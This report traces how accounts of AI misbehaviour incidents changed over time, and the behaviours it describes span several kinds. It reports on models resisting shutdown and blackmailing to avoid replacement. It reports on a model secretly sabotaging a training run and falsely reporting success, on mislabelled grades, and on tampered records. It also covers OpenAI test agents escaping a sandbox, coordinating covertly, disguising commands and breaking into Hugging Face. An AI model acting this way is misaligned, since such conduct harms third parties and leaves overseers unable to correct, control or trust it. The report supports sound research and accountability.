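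Gerson and Aditya found the same flaw, ambiguous instructions, in a different test. Models were told that they would not be deployed if they scored above 50% in arithmetic, and some then scored low, as if to protect themselves. But the instructions could be read as a request for a low score. Removing that ambiguity cut the share of low-scoring runs from 60.5% to 4.2% for DeepSeek R1 and from 31.6% to zero for o3. Confused instructions are evidently common in tests of this kind, which makes DeepMind's explanation more plausible in general, but they do not explain Grok 4's 97%.

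### How far each version travelled

The original claim spread within days. On 26 May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2025), covered it with the line "Increasingly smart systems really want to preserve themselves". The headline of Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* ends with "and it refused".

In December, Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control*, a fundraising appeal, listed discussion of the work in Nature and coverage by the Guardian, CNN, CBS and Fox News. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had referred to the work in a New York Times opinion piece, another writer had cited it in the Wall Street Journal, and a member of Congress had quoted it at a hearing. Palisade chose these examples itself, but they show the kinds of audience the claim reached.

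DeepMind researchers published their reanalysis on a forum for AI safety research. The forum lists 15 later posts and comments that link to it, some of them duplicates. The list includes only links from that forum and a related one, so it can't show whether any journalist reported on the reanalysis. No attention ratio is available for this case.

Some news readers learned of the dispute in October, when Palisade's update led to a second round of coverage. CleanTechnica (2025) mentioned that critics still considered the results flawed, then quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who said he would expect models to have a survival drive by default. Futurism described a new study that used "unambiguous" instructions, though Palisade had published such instructions in July.

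Live Science gave the fullest account of the dispute. It reported that analysts had blamed the models' resistance to shutdown on ambiguous instructions and poor training incentives, and that the resistance had persisted after Palisade rewrote the prompts. It did not name DeepMind or mention the experiment that made the objection persuasive, in which other rewritten prompts ended the resistance in three models.

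The headlines were further from the evidence. Live Science's headline suggested that models "might be developing a new 'survival drive'", and The Week's was *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’*. By then, DeepMind's researchers had argued against a survival drive, and Palisade preferred a different explanation.

Some permanent records are also one-sided. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a database of AI incidents. Its AI-generated entry, *OpenAI o3 Model Defies Shutdown Commands and Exposes Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2025), describes only the findings from May and classifies the behaviour as a malfunction that could plausibly lead to harm. That classification would still hold after the reanalysis, since DeepMind's researchers also saw a risk of accidents, but the entry does not mention that the cause is disputed.

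Palisade's fundraising appeal does not mention the reanalysis either. However, its explanation is that training produces models that "go hard" at tasks, which involves no survival drive. A commenter linked to DeepMind's post the day after the appeal appeared.

The subject was in the news again in April 2026, when Fortune reported on a working paper from two Californian universities. Seven models were given a task that would lead to another model's shutdown, and all seven took steps to protect that model. The researchers said the models had "defied their instructions". As with Palisade's test, how to interpret the result depends largely on how clear the instructions were about which goal came first.

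### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues, the AI Security Institute researchers who questioned the TaskRabbit story, cite Palisade's test in a broader critique of research on scheming. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. The gorilla Koko learned more than a thousand signs. By 1978 many researchers believed they were close to a breakthrough.

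Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, had shared these hopes when he began teaching a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. But he also recorded Nim's sessions and counted the signs. After watching the videos for hours, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence", 16 signs long, was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Terrace published his negative results, and funding for the field collapsed.

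Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the study of scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories, and language that attributes beliefs and desires to models without good grounds. Their objection to the shutdown experiments is close to DeepMind's. A model told both to answer as many questions as possible and to shut down has contradictory instructions, so it may waver between them. They suggest testing whether the same wavering occurs in harmless cases, such as when a model is told to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better.

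The dessert test would show whether the behaviour is specific to shutdowns. It would not show that the behaviour is harmless, because disabling a shutdown script, unlike recommending the wrong dessert, takes away someone's means of stopping the model. Summerfield and colleagues also write that researchers often tell models to achieve a goal "at all costs", but none of the four wordings that Palisade published in July includes such an instruction.

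Palisade's work only partly fits the comparison. Palisade reported rates instead of relying on anecdotes, and it published its transcripts, which let DeepMind's researchers build their own version of the experiment before they had Palisade's code. Palisade's July post lacked a condition in which the task and the shutdown didn't conflict, and DeepMind's researchers added one. The outcomes also differed, since Terrace's videos undermined the claim that apes were producing sentences at all, while the reanalysis left the finding of sabotage intact and changed only the likely reason for it.

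Summerfield and colleagues do not want research on scheming to end as ape-language research did. They think scheming is possible in principle and ask for better controls because they take the risk seriously.

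## The blackmail experiments and their follow-ups

Anthropic ran the other well-known test of what a model does when someone is about to switch it off, and most of the later findings about that test also came from Anthropic. The test first appeared in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which the company released on 22 May 2025. The model read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the change was having an affair. According to the passage Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*, the model "will often attempt to blackmail the engineer".

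The next day, Fortune (2025) made clear that the scenario was fictional. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) opened with the model's ability to scheme against humans. Four days later, Fortune reported a social media backlash against Anthropic for revealing the behaviour at all.

### What Anthropic tested

In June, Anthropic published a fuller study with 16 models from several companies. Each model plays Alex, an agent that can read all of an invented company's email and send messages without approval. In the main version, its instructions give it the primary goal of serving American interests. It then learns from emails that the company is adopting a more global strategy and that Kyle, a new executive, will replace it that day with a model that shares that strategy. Other emails reveal that Kyle is having an affair.

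A second version removes the goal and describes the replacement as a better model with the same priorities. A third version involves no blackmail. In it, the model has the goal and a guarantee that it will not be replaced, and a supposed competitor asks it for secret defence blueprints. Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model.

| Model | Blackmail: goal and threat of replacement | Blackmail: threat only | Leak: goal only |
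|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
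| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When the models had neither a conflicting goal nor a threat, none blackmailed anyone, and the only leak occurred in one run of Llama 4 Maverick. Access to embarrassing emails was therefore not enough to produce blackmail.

These percentages come from a situation that Anthropic built to produce misbehaviour. The researchers kept revising the prompts to make Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4 misbehave more often. They also ruled out the alternatives: colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, nobody could reach the chief executive, and Kyle's likely successors agreed with the plan. They did not tune the prompts on other companies' models, so the table is a poor guide to which company's models are safest.

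Anthropic stated most of these limits at the time. It added that the prompts put the important facts close together, which may have made models more likely to use all of them. It knew of no case of this kind in real use, with its own models or anyone else's, and did not expect such cases to be common.

### Whether unclear instructions explain it

People outside Anthropic have applied the main argument from the shutdown dispute to this test too. The instructions give the model a primary goal, the company in the scenario then acts against that goal, and nobody has told the model whether the goal or the company's decisions take priority. On this view, much of the blackmail is a poor response to ambiguous instructions.

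The study's variants support this for some models. When Anthropic removed the goal, the blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero for GPT-4.1 and from 65% to 1% for Sonnet 3.7. But Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 78%, even without a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. Some models wrote that they did not trust the description of their replacement, so suspicion may have played a part, but that is different from conflicting instructions.

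In another variant, Anthropic gave Opus 4 the goal and the threat but added three prohibitions, including one against using personal affairs "as leverage". Blackmail fell from 96% to 37% and leaking from 96% to 75%. Anthropic concluded that simple instructions don't reliably prevent the behaviour. The ambiguity argument could still apply, because Anthropic didn't state whether the prohibitions outranked the primary goal. In Google DeepMind's shutdown tests, Gemini always complied once the prompt specified which instruction took precedence. An explicit ranking would have made Anthropic's test fairer, but a ban on using personal affairs as leverage leaves little doubt that blackmail is forbidden.

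The ambiguity argument also explains why a model would resist replacement better than it explains why a model would threaten someone. Several models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, but these transcripts contain little evidence that the models interpreted their instructions as permitting blackmail. Unclear instructions probably explain most of the blackmail by GPT-4.1 but not much of the blackmail by Opus 4, the model in the headlines.

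### Anthropic's explanation

On 8 May 2026, Anthropic published an account of why its models had blackmailed and how it had stopped them. It appeared as a public post, *Teaching Claude why*, and as a longer technical version of the same title by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026).

A model first learns to predict text, mostly from the internet, in a stage called pretraining. Later training shapes how it behaves. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether this later training had accidentally rewarded blackmail, and concluded that it had mostly failed to cover the situation in the experiments. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in harmless behaviour consisted of chats without tool use. When given an email account and a crisis, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in such a story.

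Some of their evidence supports this. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, possibly because the other name weakened its trained character. Further training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

It is less certain that science fiction about evil AIs caused the blackmail, because stories about good AIs could reduce blackmail whatever its cause. Kutasov and colleagues wrote only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. A direct test would remove stories about rogue AIs from the pretraining text and check whether blackmail became rarer, but they report no such test.

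### Which training changes worked

Most of the experiments used Sonnet 4 and averaged its rate of misbehaviour across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a temptation very similar to those in the tests. This only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the responses also reasoned about the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

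A set about one twenty-eighth the size of the larger one worked equally well. In these examples a user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma, and the AI gives advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

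In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding tools and more varied instructions to existing training exercises had a smaller effect.

Training on the advice and the constitution documents gives better evidence of a general improvement than training on near-copies of the test, because the advice and the documents do not resemble the test. Training on near-copies lowered the score but did not improve results on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

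### What a perfect score shows

Anthropic reports in its public post that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has achieved a perfect score on the test, meaning it never blackmailed anyone. These later scores don't show that the original 96% result was wrong, because that figure describes Opus 4. The update supports the original finding, since Kutasov and colleagues saw Sonnet 4 misbehave in tests of this kind before they retrained it.

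A perfect score also doesn't show that the problem is gone. In a system card that Willison quotes, Anthropic chose not to report full results on these scenarios for Haiku 4.5, the first model in the series. Its responses had often included remarks that it was in a test, and the company did not trust the results to represent how it would behave in a real crisis. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were also the two released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test.

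Anthropic did not train later models on those scenarios, so those models' scores are stronger evidence. But the pretraining data of any model trained after the story of Kyle's affair spread across the internet may include descriptions of the test. Kutasov and colleagues ruled this out for their experimental models by choosing ones whose pretraining predated the 2025 study.

Models can behave very differently when they recognise a test. In 500 runs of the 2025 study, Anthropic asked Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in an evaluation. Even if it had blackmailed in every run where it took no position, the overall rate would have been below 30%, compared with at least 86% in the versions without this instruction. A newer model that raises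 the question unprompted could therefore score much better without having better values.

Researchers have tested this possibility on Sonnet 4.5. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the blackmail emails activated internal features associated with artificial situations. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed such features, misbehaviour sometimes increased, but the model remained at least as well aligned as earlier ones. Recognising the test therefore seems to explain only part of the improvement. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, though this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

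Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 did. Kutasov and colleagues state that a score of zero is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations".

### Other failures in newer models

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the blackmail study, looked for new failures instead of repeating the old test. It put models from six developers into simulated workplaces and described four kinds of failure.

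In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional project to remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states. After the project lead overruled its objection, Gemini replaced a file so that the training run would leave the model unchanged, then reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted the substitution only when the lead asked direct questions. Gemini interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another eight. Most of the 11 other models tested sometimes interfered openly, but only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and only once.

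In another scenario, a founder closing a company wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. This differs from blackmail because the model is carrying out a harmful request from its user. In the fourth kind of failure, models coached people to disclose confidential information.

The Claude models did worst at grading. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, the other AI had refused for ethical reasons, so the correct label was "non-compliant". They told the models that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong label in 82.2% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 85.6%, compared with 11.1% for GPT-5.5. When the prompt said instead that the correct label would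 protect the refusals, Mythos Preview's error rate on the same transcripts fell to 16.7%, so the stated use of the label must have influenced its answers.

These rates come from a deliberate search for failures, and Lynch and colleagues warn against using them to rank models. They chose grading transcripts that involved values Claude models tend to defend, and in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, Gemini voiced suspicion that it was being tested. The results still show that models can stop blackmailing Kyle and yet act against instructions for reasons of their own.

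The 2025 statement that no real-world case was known is also out of date. Lynch and colleagues cite the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer as a real-world warning sign, though its operator's role remains unclear. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, and none of these actions was blackmail.

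### What readers learned from the 2026 coverage

At least eleven outlets covered the May update, so this follow-up did get attention. No reach figures are available for either round of coverage, so an attention ratio can't be calculated. Most headlines focused on the science fiction explanation, which gave reporters something new to write about. Elon Musk joked on X that he might share the blame.

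Most articles made clear that the result was old. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) placed it in "a theoretical testing scenario last year", and Palat's *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* dated the tests to 2025 and called the executive fictional.

Other reporters made it less clear that nobody had been in danger. Siddell (2026) repeated the headline's claim in the first sentence of *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil* and mentioned a fictional company only in the third paragraph. In *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, Vermes described a "blackmail incident" involving a human user, but did say it happened during testing. Vermes also accused Anthropic of blaming the internet instead of its own poor training, although both versions of the update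 had named gaps in that training as a cause.

Several outlets featured the 96% figure prominently. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) opened with the scene and the figure, but later explained that the figure was not a real-world rate and that newer models had scored zero. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Maybe me too’*, wrote that "across 16 models, Claude threatened blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios", as if all 16 models were versions of Claude. The models came from several companies, and only two, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%.

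Most articles reported that newer models had stopped blackmailing, though Vermes did not. Fewer explained how little that proves. Bölling, in *Anthropic finds answer*, put the 96% in the subheading and said the problem was "now considered solved". Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, reported that later models "never" blackmailed, without any of Anthropic's caveats. The Jerusalem Post came closest to the company's position, reporting both the perfect scores and that Anthropic still treated agentic misalignment as an active problem. Bölling, Leistner, Rogelberg and The Next Web all left out that Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios like the test.

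The coverage also contained smaller errors. IFLScience reported that Claude was a bit more likely to blackmail people under another name, but the published comparison came from the cancer research test, and Kutasov and colleagues called the difference significant.

The old 96% figure kept circulating after May. On 2 August, a Free Republic forum user reposted Space Daily's *Claude tried to blackmail its testers in 96% of trials* (2026). The target was an invented character, not a tester. None of the paragraphs quoted in the post mentioned that newer Claude models had stopped blackmailing.

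## How AI developers and evaluators revise their accounts

Anthropic revised its account of the blackmail experiments, which harmed nobody, over about a year. In July 2026, two companies had to revise their accounts of a real attack while still investigating it. AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Over the next six weeks, the published accounts became milder in some details and worse in others, and they changed category twice.

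### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI's test

Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The company wrote that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion, reaching a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It did not know which model powered the agents, but guessed that it was either a hosted model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. At this point the case looked like misuse, with somebody directing AI agents at a target.

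Five days later, OpenAI (2026) admitted that the models were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents find and exploit software flaws. For the test, it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but they found a way onto the internet and then, without being told to, got into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had guessed wrong about the model, but its main claim, that AI agents had run the attack, was correct.

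OpenAI published this post only one day after it connected its agents to the intrusion, but the tone drew criticism. The title described the two companies as partners addressing an incident, and the post invited security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

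The post also left many questions unanswered. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident on 23 July. The next day the company promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026).

### The corrections of late July

On 27 July Hugging Face published a timeline reconstructing about 17,600 actions by the agents, then corrected it in at least three places. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) traces the changes through the company's public edit records.

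One correction concerned duration. The campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half of them. The difference affects which logs an investigator has to search. The two periods are also easy to confuse. The Decoder reported 17,600 actions over two and a half days, but that count covers the full campaign.

Another correction to Hugging Face's timeline weakened a claim about the datasets the agents had opened. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary written before the edit, describes five datasets "holding solutions" to the benchmark's challenges. In the edited version, which Schneier quoted on 3 August in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face wrote only that the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to the challenges and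 solutions.

The last correction concerned the role of third parties. The agents had used a program hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company, as a base for the attack. Hugging Face clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's test and that an unknown third party had set up the program on Modal. Fortune (2026) had reported on 29 July that OpenAI's agent accessed Modal's systems. OpenAI later said that the agents had taken over one customer's application and had not compromised Modal's platform.

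OpenAI added its own updates on 28 and 29 July. It explained that the "pre-release" model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release. This made the story milder, because the original phrase suggested that the public would soon have the model. OpenAI also disclosed something more serious in another update: the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. It mentioned only in brackets that they had done the same with "a few" more accounts during other evaluations.

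### Further incidents and earlier warnings

On 4 August OpenAI disclosed two more incidents, both in tests run by outside evaluators, and stressed that they were separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models in its test had created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, manipulated people who maintain software there and sent deceptive emails. In the other test, run by the company Irregular, models got internet access by mistake and broke into a real website that shared its name with the test's fictional company. Axios noted that this incident closely resembled a case Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

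A week earlier, OpenAI had written that it knew of no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face intrusion. That may still be true, since neither new case amounted to taking over a whole platform. But someone who had read only the July post would have thought the intrusion was more isolated than it was.

The next day, OpenAI staff gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) sets out the sequence of events from the video. OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, heard that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that its own agents were responsible for the break-in. In July, straight after describing how a model got into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI had written that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team had noticed strange activity on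 OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had found and stopped the break-in itself and announced it before OpenAI knew that its models were involved.

The fullest accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report and a blog post. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, published a separate review with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

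In its technical report, OpenAI described warning signs that its July post had not mentioned. On 12 May an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission.

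A stronger warning came a month later, on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had built a new message board and were back on the internet.

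In its August technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post that month, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have". The blog post is more candid on this point but leaves the alert of 27 June out of its 16-step timeline. The omission matters because, by then, staff had identified both the message board and the test behind it. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board, so at least part of the failure was that information did not reach them.

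The August accounts also changed the reported scale of the incident. Hugging Face's timeline mostly refers to "the agent". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters on 19 July. Agents running on another unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra, were also active that day and regained administrator access to Artifactory. OpenAI had said earlier in August that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. The report does not contradict that, but it shows that a model in the same family had misbehaved in a related episode.

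| What changed | How it changed | Effect on the earlier account |
|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible | From an unknown attacker to OpenAI's models in a test | Reclassified |
| The unreleased model | From "pre-release" to a prototype never meant for release | Milder |
| Duration | Four and a half days in total, two and a half of them inside Hugging Face | Clearer |
| The five datasets | From holding solutions to appearing related to them | Milder |
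| Third parties | The benchmark's maintainers and Modal's platform cleared, four accounts on other services added | Mixed |
| Warning signs | From none mentioned to several between May and July | Worse |
| OpenAI's own systems | From movement within a test network to administrator access to a research cluster | Worse |
| Number of agents | From "the agent" to about 700 | Worse |

### From a cyber incident to misalignment

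In July OpenAI called the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident", which Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted the same day. The company's main lesson was that security and safety must keep pace with what models can do. It mentioned alignment only in the last of five planned actions, together with better protections and monitoring. Fortune (2026) was already discussing the case as one of misalignment on 22 July.

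By 26 August OpenAI was using the word itself. In the blog post it wrote that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and it described the incident as a "warning shot". It identified four patterns behind the behaviour:

- reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its trainers did not intend
- persistence on tasks that seemed impossible
- unauthorised communication between agents
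- agents adopting one another's goals

The facts in the July post were enough to raise the question of misalignment, since the agents had left their sandbox and attacked a company unrelated to their task. The August documents showed what the agents had written during the attack. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, paused, and went ahead after a second agent posted "GO". These agents had not mistaken Hugging Face for part of the exercise, so their behaviour went beyond ordinary error.

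One agent read about the attack on the message board, called it "clearly unethical" and declined to join the others. Agents with the same training could therefore act very differently, and a statement about what "the model" did hides that variation.

OpenAI applied the new emphasis unevenly. In the introduction to the technical report, it described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests, which is close to its July position. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in an interview with the journalist Alex Heath. According to a quotation on the blog thezvi, he said that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

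### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The explanation of the agents' motive also changed. In July both companies described the intrusion as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR concluded that theft was not the main motive, because the agents already had a way to produce the answers when they attacked Hugging Face.

An ExploitGym task requires an agent to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so any of them could produce the correct flag without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they got the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

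OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include that check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

METR's explanation makes the episode look worse in one respect, because it involves concealment. Agents researched how to edit or delete the records of their actions, and in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised at least one command as another. All the cases METR found were small tests, and it saw no sign of large-scale falsification of records.

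OpenAI partly agrees with METR in its blog post. It lists the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, but also says that most agents already had the correct flag and continued in case the scorer rejected it. Both explanations can be true if the agents looked for solutions first and turned to the scorer later. METR's review covers the later stage in more detail, and its account of the motive for the attack itself is better supported than OpenAI's.

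### Misaligned agents or poor containment

Dubach, writing before the August reports, placed most of the responsibility for the incident on the company's operations and objected to treating the agents as rogue. People had chosen the goal, the tools, the computing power and the permissions, and a package service had given the agents a route to the internet. "What bothers me is how ordinary the failure looks", he wrote. He wanted short-lived credentials, narrow network access and a rule to stop any test as soon as it crosses a boundary.

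OpenAI's own findings give this reading a good deal of support. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. METR reports the benchmark authors' estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI had therefore given very persistent agents tasks that may have had no legitimate solution. Many of the sandboxes also shared a single set of Artifactory credentials until early July.

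OpenAI had effective safeguards but did not use them in these tests. Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, adding the software and instructions used with the public version of ChatGPT could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

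These failures explain how the agents got out, but not why they tried. Better network controls would have protected Hugging Face without making the agents less willing to attack it. In the dispute over the shutdown experiments, Google DeepMind's researchers could argue that the models' instructions were unclear. That argument is weaker here because METR found that the instructions clearly told agents to use only one specified vulnerability, and the agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it.

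OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, so they may have treated messages from other agents as legitimate instructions. METR did not investigate whether they did.

OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found increasing rates of complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or evaluation code. The training had then reinforced this behaviour. If this was part of the cause, the agents were misaligned and OpenAI's own training process had helped make them so. The labels "security incident" and "misaligned AI" each leave out part of this explanation.

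### What the outside review covered

METR's review is the only one of the August documents that OpenAI did not write, so its limits matter. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later.

METR therefore did not investigate several of the most damaging parts of the story, including the signs OpenAI missed in May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. It also did not investigate the company's response or its plans to prevent a repeat. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check the claims in it. The two documents came out on the same day and agree on much, but METR's review is not an endorsement of OpenAI's account of its own conduct.

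Within its scope, METR had unusually good access. It read about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning intact, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. The original plan was a two-day visit to read about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler search. The wider set matters because a sample picked for signs of wrongdoing tends to leave out agents that did nothing wrong.

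METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy. It did accept roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. This covered an expense of the work more than it rewarded METR, but it meant that the investigators relied on OpenAI for their tools as well as their evidence.

A bigger concern is that METR analyzed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so AI agents running on that model did much of the analysis. These agents made errors that METR did not catch for some time. One summary, for example, did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously when it submitted a deceptive code change to Hugging Face. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but could not rule it out.

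OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the review, except a description of the terms. METR stated at the start of the document that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR's private report had contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some reasoning and marked it with curly brackets.

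Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important. METR acknowledged that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. A reviewer who admits such pressures deserves more trust than one who hides them, though an investigator with a legal right to the evidence would have less need to please the company.

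### Whether the later reports reached as many people

Nobody appears to have counted the coverage of OpenAI's admission and of the August reports, so the attention each received can't be compared in numbers. The admission was easy to report. In headlines quoted by Straight Arrow, CNBC wrote that OpenAI's models "broke out of training environment" and ABC7 that the company's technology had "acted on its own". The August reports ran to more than 120 pages and contained no comparable surprise.

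Some coverage was quick and careful. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported in Fortune on the same day that media accounts had commonly got the agents' motive wrong, and quoted METR's explanation. Forlini also listed what OpenAI had left out, including the exact prompt it had given the agents. METR's review describes those instructions but does not reproduce them in full.

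Forlini criticised OpenAI's technical report for omitting the messages that OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat. OpenAI's accompanying blog post includes many messages and excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Someone who read only one of them would miss important material, since the alert of 27 June is in the report and most of the agents' own words are in the post.

### Old pages and new findings

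When OpenAI revised its July post, it put dated updates at the top and left the original wording below, including the phrase "pre-release model", which the updates corrected. Readers can see what the company believed on 21 July and when it changed its mind, but only if they read the updates first and remember them when they reach the older passage.

One addition was less clear. The post opens with an undated promise to publish a technical report "in the coming weeks". OpenAI probably added it around 24 July, when it gave journalists a statement with almost the same wording. The addition changes no factual claim, but OpenAI could easily have dated it.

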